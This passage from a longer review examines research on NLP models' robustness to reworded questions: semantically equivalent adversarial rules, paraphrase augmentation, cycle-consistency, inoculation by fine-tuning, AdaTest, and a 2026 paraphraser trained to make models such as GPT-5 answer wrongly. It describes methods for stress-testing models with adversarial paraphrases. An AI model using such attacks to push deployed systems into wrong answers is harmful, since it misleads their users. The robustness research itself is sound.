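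The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers rebuilt the sensitivity set for the retrained model. If they kept the set of questions that the original model answered correctly, some of the retrained model's errors would have nothing to do with rewording. They seem to have rebuilt it. Accuracy on photographs fell from 55.6% to 54.3%, so the retrained model got at least 2.3% (1.3/55.6) of the questions that the original model answered correctly wrong in their original wording. An error rate of only 1.4% on rewritten versions of those same questions would be unlikely, unless the losses fell mostly on questions that no rule matches. If the researchers did rebuild the set, the 1.4% is a fair measure of how often the rules still change the retrained model's right answers.

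### Three claims about a repair

The 2018 test shows only whether the accepted rules still flip the model's answers, because the same rules produced both the rewritten training copies and the test examples. A developer can't conclude from it that other rewordings now flip fewer answers, or that the model's answers now follow the meaning of the question.

That result still has some value. The validation questions and pictures were new to the model, so it can't simply have memorised the copies. But a developer could do about as well without retraining the photograph model, by adding a step that changes "Which" back to "What", "colour" to "color" and "Where's" to "Where is" before the question reaches it. For three of the four rules, the model would again receive the original question and give its original, correct answer, though the model itself would be as fragile as before. The fourth rule,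 "WP VBZ → WP's", is harder to undo because "What's" can stand for "What is" or "What has".

The researchers don't report two experiments that would have tested other rewordings with little extra work. One was to leave "color → colour" out of the training copies and check whether the retrained model still failed on it. The other was to run the whole search again on the retrained model and count the new rules it produced.

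Testing whether a model follows meaning is harder, because it takes inputs that should change the answer as well as inputs that should not. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) show why both are needed in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They tested a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land" implies that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but not that they "have promised to lend Italy", which makes Italy the thing lent. BERT was right on 99.92% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, but on only 2.25% of those where it contradicted the first. It had accepted nearly every pair with enough words in common. A sensitivity set contains only rewordings that should not change the answer, so a model with this defect could score almost perfectly on one.

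### What a wrong rule teaches

Rule augmentation can even create this defect. For example, the subjects rejected the rule "on → in". If the training data contain "What is on the box?" with the answer "a cat", this rule adds "What is in the box?" with the same answer. Training then penalizes the model whenever it distinguishes the two prepositions.

The effect depends on how many wrong copies there are. Suppose the data contain $n$ genuine questions of the "in" kind and the rule adds $m$ wrong copies that the model cannot tell apart from them. Training with the usual logarithmic penalty picks the probability $p$ of the right answer that minimises

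$$-n\log p-m\log(1-p),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

With 40 genuine questions and 60 wrong copies, $p$ is 0.4, and the model does best by giving the wrong answer. In real data the pictures differ, so the model has other clues, but training still pushes it to ignore the preposition.

The sensitivity set can't reveal the damage, because its questions are generated with the same rule used to rewrite the training data, and the original answers are still marked correct. The more the model has learned to ignore the difference between "on" and "in", the higher it scores. Ordinary validation data would reveal the damage only if they contained enough questions whose answers depend on the preposition. The main safeguard in 2018 was human approval of each rule, which much of the later work omitted.

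### Rewordings outside the rules

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, replaced fixed rules with a network that rewrites a whole question around a suggested word or phrase. For "incompatible with", the network produced versions with "inconsistent with" and "not compatible with". The suggestions came from a later edition of the paraphrase dictionary PPDB. To make a test set, they rewrote questions from the SQuAD development data, had two crowdworkers judge each of 3,000 results, and kept one rewording per question from those that both workers considered equivalent, which left 1,062 questions. All three models in the study did worse on these questions than on the originals, even though nobody had chosen the rewordings to fool a particular model.

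They then added 25,000 automatic paraphrases of training questions, which no person had checked, and retrained the models. They also wrote 56 harder questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the paragraph. "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" became "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", and the word "televised" changed the model's answer from 2009 to 1963. For these questions, they retrained the models separately on 25,000 paraphrases that borrowed words from the paragraph in the same way. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions answered exactly right.

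| Model | Test questions | Original wording | Reworded | Reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,062 from the network | 888 | 848 | 859 |
| DrQA | 1,062 from the network | 715 | 693 | 715 |
| BiDAF | 1,062 from the network | 720 | 678 | 703 |
| BERT | 56 written by hand | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| DrQA | 56 written by hand | 40 | 22 | 23 |
| BiDAF | 56 written by hand | 42 | 17 | 22 |

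On the network's own paraphrases, BiDAF recovered 25 of the 42 answers it had lost and BERT 11 of 40. These were new questions with many different substitutions, so the result is somewhat more general than one from a fixed list of rules, but the same network wrote both the training copies and the test. The handwritten questions are better evidence about unseen wordings, although the training copies used the same technique. On the handwritten questions, the gains range from half of the lost answers for BERT to one in 18 for DrQA, but a set of 56 is too small to support strong conclusions from either figure. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points after the milder retraining and by 0.7 to 1.4 points after the stronger one.

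Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Equivalent Adversarial Data Augmentation for Visual Question Answering*, followed the 2018 method much more closely. They paraphrased questions about images by round-trip translation through Portuguese and French and ranked the results by the same semantic score, with a penalty for candidates more than four edits away from the original. For each question, they used the highest-scoring paraphrase whether or not it changed the model's answer. They added these paraphrases to training during five of the 25 passes through the data, together with image features slightly altered to mislead the model.

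| | Original training | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 63.32% | 65.16% |
| Accuracy on paraphrases | 54.03% | 63.18% |
| Answers that change under paraphrase | 36.72% | 18.8% |

Retraining shrank the accuracy gap between original and paraphrased questions from 9.3 points to 2.0, a reduction of almost four-fifths. It cut the share of answers that changed under paraphrasing by about half, to almost one in five. Tang and colleagues call this share a flip rate, but it counts any change, including changes to answers that were wrong to begin with. The same generator again supplied both the training and test paraphrases. The paper does not report the flip rate after training on paraphrases alone, so it is unclear how much the altered images contributed.

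Some of those answers perhaps ought to change. Four people judged 100 of the paraphrases and on average rated 84% of them similar to the original question. If the other 16% differed in meaning, a model that had learned to give the old answer anyway would score as more robust but actually be worse. Training on the paraphrases still raised accuracy on the original questions, to 64.69% even without the image changes. When Tang and colleagues tried a standard but less careful recipe that inserts, deletes and swaps words, that accuracy dropped to 62.73%.

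Neither study used rewordings that people had written freely. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, collected three of these for each of 40,504 questions about images and never trained on them. A second group of people checked that the rewordings were grammatical and kept the question's intent.

In their repair, the model answers a question, a second network generates a new question from that answer and the image, and the model must then answer the new question correctly too. This requires no paraphraser. Many of the generated questions were faulty, so the researchers added a filter that keeps a question only if the model already answers it correctly or if the question's encoding is very close to that of the original. BUTD, the model that Tang and colleagues later used, scored 65.38% on ordinary validation questions without the repair,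 60.84% with the repair but no filter, and 65.53% with both. This is direct evidence that training on wrong rewordings can be worse than training on none.

The table below shows the results on the human rewordings before and after the repair. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model earned some credit for each of the four wordings.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Accuracy, human rewordings | Right on all four wordings |
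|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 61.51 → 62.44 | 51.22 → 52.58 | 34.47 → 42.55 |
| Pythia | 64.08 → 64.52 | 54.20 → 55.65 | 39.49 → 44.30 |
| BAN | 64.97 → 65.87 | 55.87 → 56.59 | 39.87 → 48.18 |

The last column looks like a success, and Shah and colleagues present it as one, but the other two are less encouraging. Human rewording lowered the three models' accuracy by 10.3, 9.9 and 9.1 points before the repair, and by 9.9, 8.9 and 9.3 points afterwards. The models still lost about as much accuracy on people's wordings, but the questions they got right in one wording were now more often the ones they got right in another. A user would hardly notice the difference without trying several phrasings, which would now produce fewer contradictions.

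### Why such repairs can stay narrow

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used retraining as a diagnostic test. They took a model that failed on a set of deliberately difficult examples and trained it a little further on a small sample of them. If the failures disappear and ordinary accuracy holds, they attribute the failures to a lack of variety in the original training data. If nothing improves, they attribute the failures to the model's design. If ordinary accuracy falls, they conclude that the difficult examples conflict with the original data in some way.

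One test set used the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, and added the words "and true is true" to each second sentence. Training a model called ESIM on only 100 such examples closed over 90% of the performance gap. But further training on misspelled words barely helped, even for a version of ESIM that also read individual letters.

In the 2018 study, retraining on rule-rewritten data nearly eliminated the errors and roughly preserved ordinary accuracy, which suggests that the original training data lacked variety. Fixing the errors with only 100 examples would have been stronger evidence for this, but Ribeiro and colleagues rewrote the training set wherever a rule matched. They also did not report how few rewritten copies would have sufficed.

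A model can also close the gap without learning the intended skill. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on 400 of the paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added a misleading sentence. That removed more than 60% of the gap but lowered performance on ordinary questions. The misleading sentence always came last, and the model had probably learned to ignore the end of the paragraph. On a set about numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic from. It didn't need arithmetic, because three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the set right. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral".

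Rozen and colleagues tested numerical reasoning again with a better design. BERT had to judge, for instance, that a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2, and it seemed to have learned this after 10,000 training examples. They then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. Accuracy was much higher on new sentences with numbers in that range than on sentences with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, where it had levelled off below 70% by 20,000 examples. They suspect that BERT had mostly memorised which particular numbers are larger than others.

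Results were more mixed for sentences like the one about lending land to Italy. After training on one verb, BERT did about as well on verbs it had not seen in this construction. But when trained on short, simple sentences, it did worse on long, complicated ones than when trained on long, complicated sentences.

The NOUN tag in the SEAR "What NOUN → Which NOUN" gives the training copies many different nouns, so the repair probably works for nouns that never occurred in them. But "Which" always stands directly before a noun in these copies. The 2018 results don't show how the repaired model would handle a question like "Which of the two dogs is asleep?", where "Which" is followed by "of".

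### Testing again after the repair

A developer can deal with narrow repairs by looking for new failures after each one. Ribeiro and Lundberg later built AdaTest around this idea, modelling it on the test-and-debug cycle of ordinary software (*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, 2022). A language model proposes test cases, and a person checks and organises them, which steers the next proposals. Once there are enough failures, the developer fixes them, for example by further training, and testing resumes. The tests come with labels, so they can also serve as training data (Microsoft, *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs*, 2022).

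In experiments on eight tasks, Ribeiro and Lundberg found that AdaTest made people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as existing methods did, and helped them fix bugs without adding new ones. Unlike the 2018 repair, AdaTest tests the repaired model on new examples, which can expose a repair that works only on the training examples. It also lets people add cases where the answer should change, which a list of SEARs cannot contain. In the same year, Shikhar Murty and others used natural-language patches, which let a developer correct the model with a plain English statement, such as what a slang expression means, instead of a batch of rewritten examples.

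### Paraphrase training for language models

Language models still need such repairs. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that make other models fail. The model earned a reward only when a judge model accepted the paraphrase as equivalent and, in the last stage of training, only when the paraphrase also led Qwen2.5-3B to a wrong answer. This last condition is close to the definition of an SEA, but the model learns to write adversaries instead of searching for them. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, a single paraphrase per question turned 9.91% of GPT-5's right answers into wrong ones. With five paraphrases per question, at least one did so for 26.04%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.12% and 86.70%.

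Yu and colleagues then used paraphrases of SimpleQuestions training questions to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, which had played no part in training the paraphraser. Their test is much better than the one from 2018. It uses eight paraphrases per question from each of four paraphrasers, keeps those that the judge accepts, and includes a second set of questions, PopQA, that supplied no training data. They report the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording and the share that it gets right in at least one. The difference is the share that it gets right in some wordings but not others.

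| Questions | Paraphraser | Right in every wording | Right in some wordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | Hallucination-R1 | 6.08 → 16.93 | 32.25 → 18.51 |
| SimpleQuestions | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.72 → 18.33 | 36.31 → 17.63 |
| PopQA | Hallucination-R1 | 3.79 → 8.06 | 20.53 → 14.97 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.09 → 10.62 | 20.38 → 13.87 |

The improvement is at least as large on DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases as on those from the paraphraser that wrote the training data. Of the studies here, this one best supports the idea that training on some rewordings also helps with others.

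Retraining also made some wrong answers more consistent. With DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases of SimpleQuestions, the share of questions with mixed answers fell by 18.7 points. Questions that the model now got right every time account for 12.6 of these points, and questions that it now got wrong every time account for the other 6.1. Yu and colleagues interpret the pattern as better consistency on facts that the model already knew. That fits the 12.6 points, but the other 6.1 come from questions that the model had answered correctly in some wording before training and in none of those tested afterwards. Average accuracy over all the paraphrases still rose by 4.7 points.

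It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the paraphrases. Fine-tuning on the original SimpleQuestions wordings might also have made the answers steadier, for instance by getting the model used to the short answers the dataset expects. Yu and colleagues report no comparison with a model fine-tuned that way and describe the experiment as preliminary.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tried to train the comparison of wordings itself. The fine-tuned model has to restate a multiple-choice question in its own words and check that the same option is still correct. Each test question came in three versions, the original and one paraphrase each by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choi's measure of consistency starts from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over the three versions, averaged over all questions, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2. Converted back into average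 standard deviations, where lower is better, the results are:

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 → 0.162 | 0.264 → 0.201 | 73.8% → 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.158 → 0.138 | 0.151 → 0.163 | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.139 → 0.132 | 0.045 → 0.035 | 94.2% → 95.1% |

In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. Only Qwen improved on both counts.

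Llama's gains are the largest but the least reliable, because Choi built the test from questions on which this same model succeeded reliably in one or two of the three wordings but not in all of them. Almost any change to the model, useful or not, would disturb that pattern and make the model look more consistent. The fine-tuned versions of all three models also received instructions to paraphrase the question before answering, and the original versions did not, so some of the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the training. The same two paraphrasers wrote both the training and test questions, as in most of the earlier studies.
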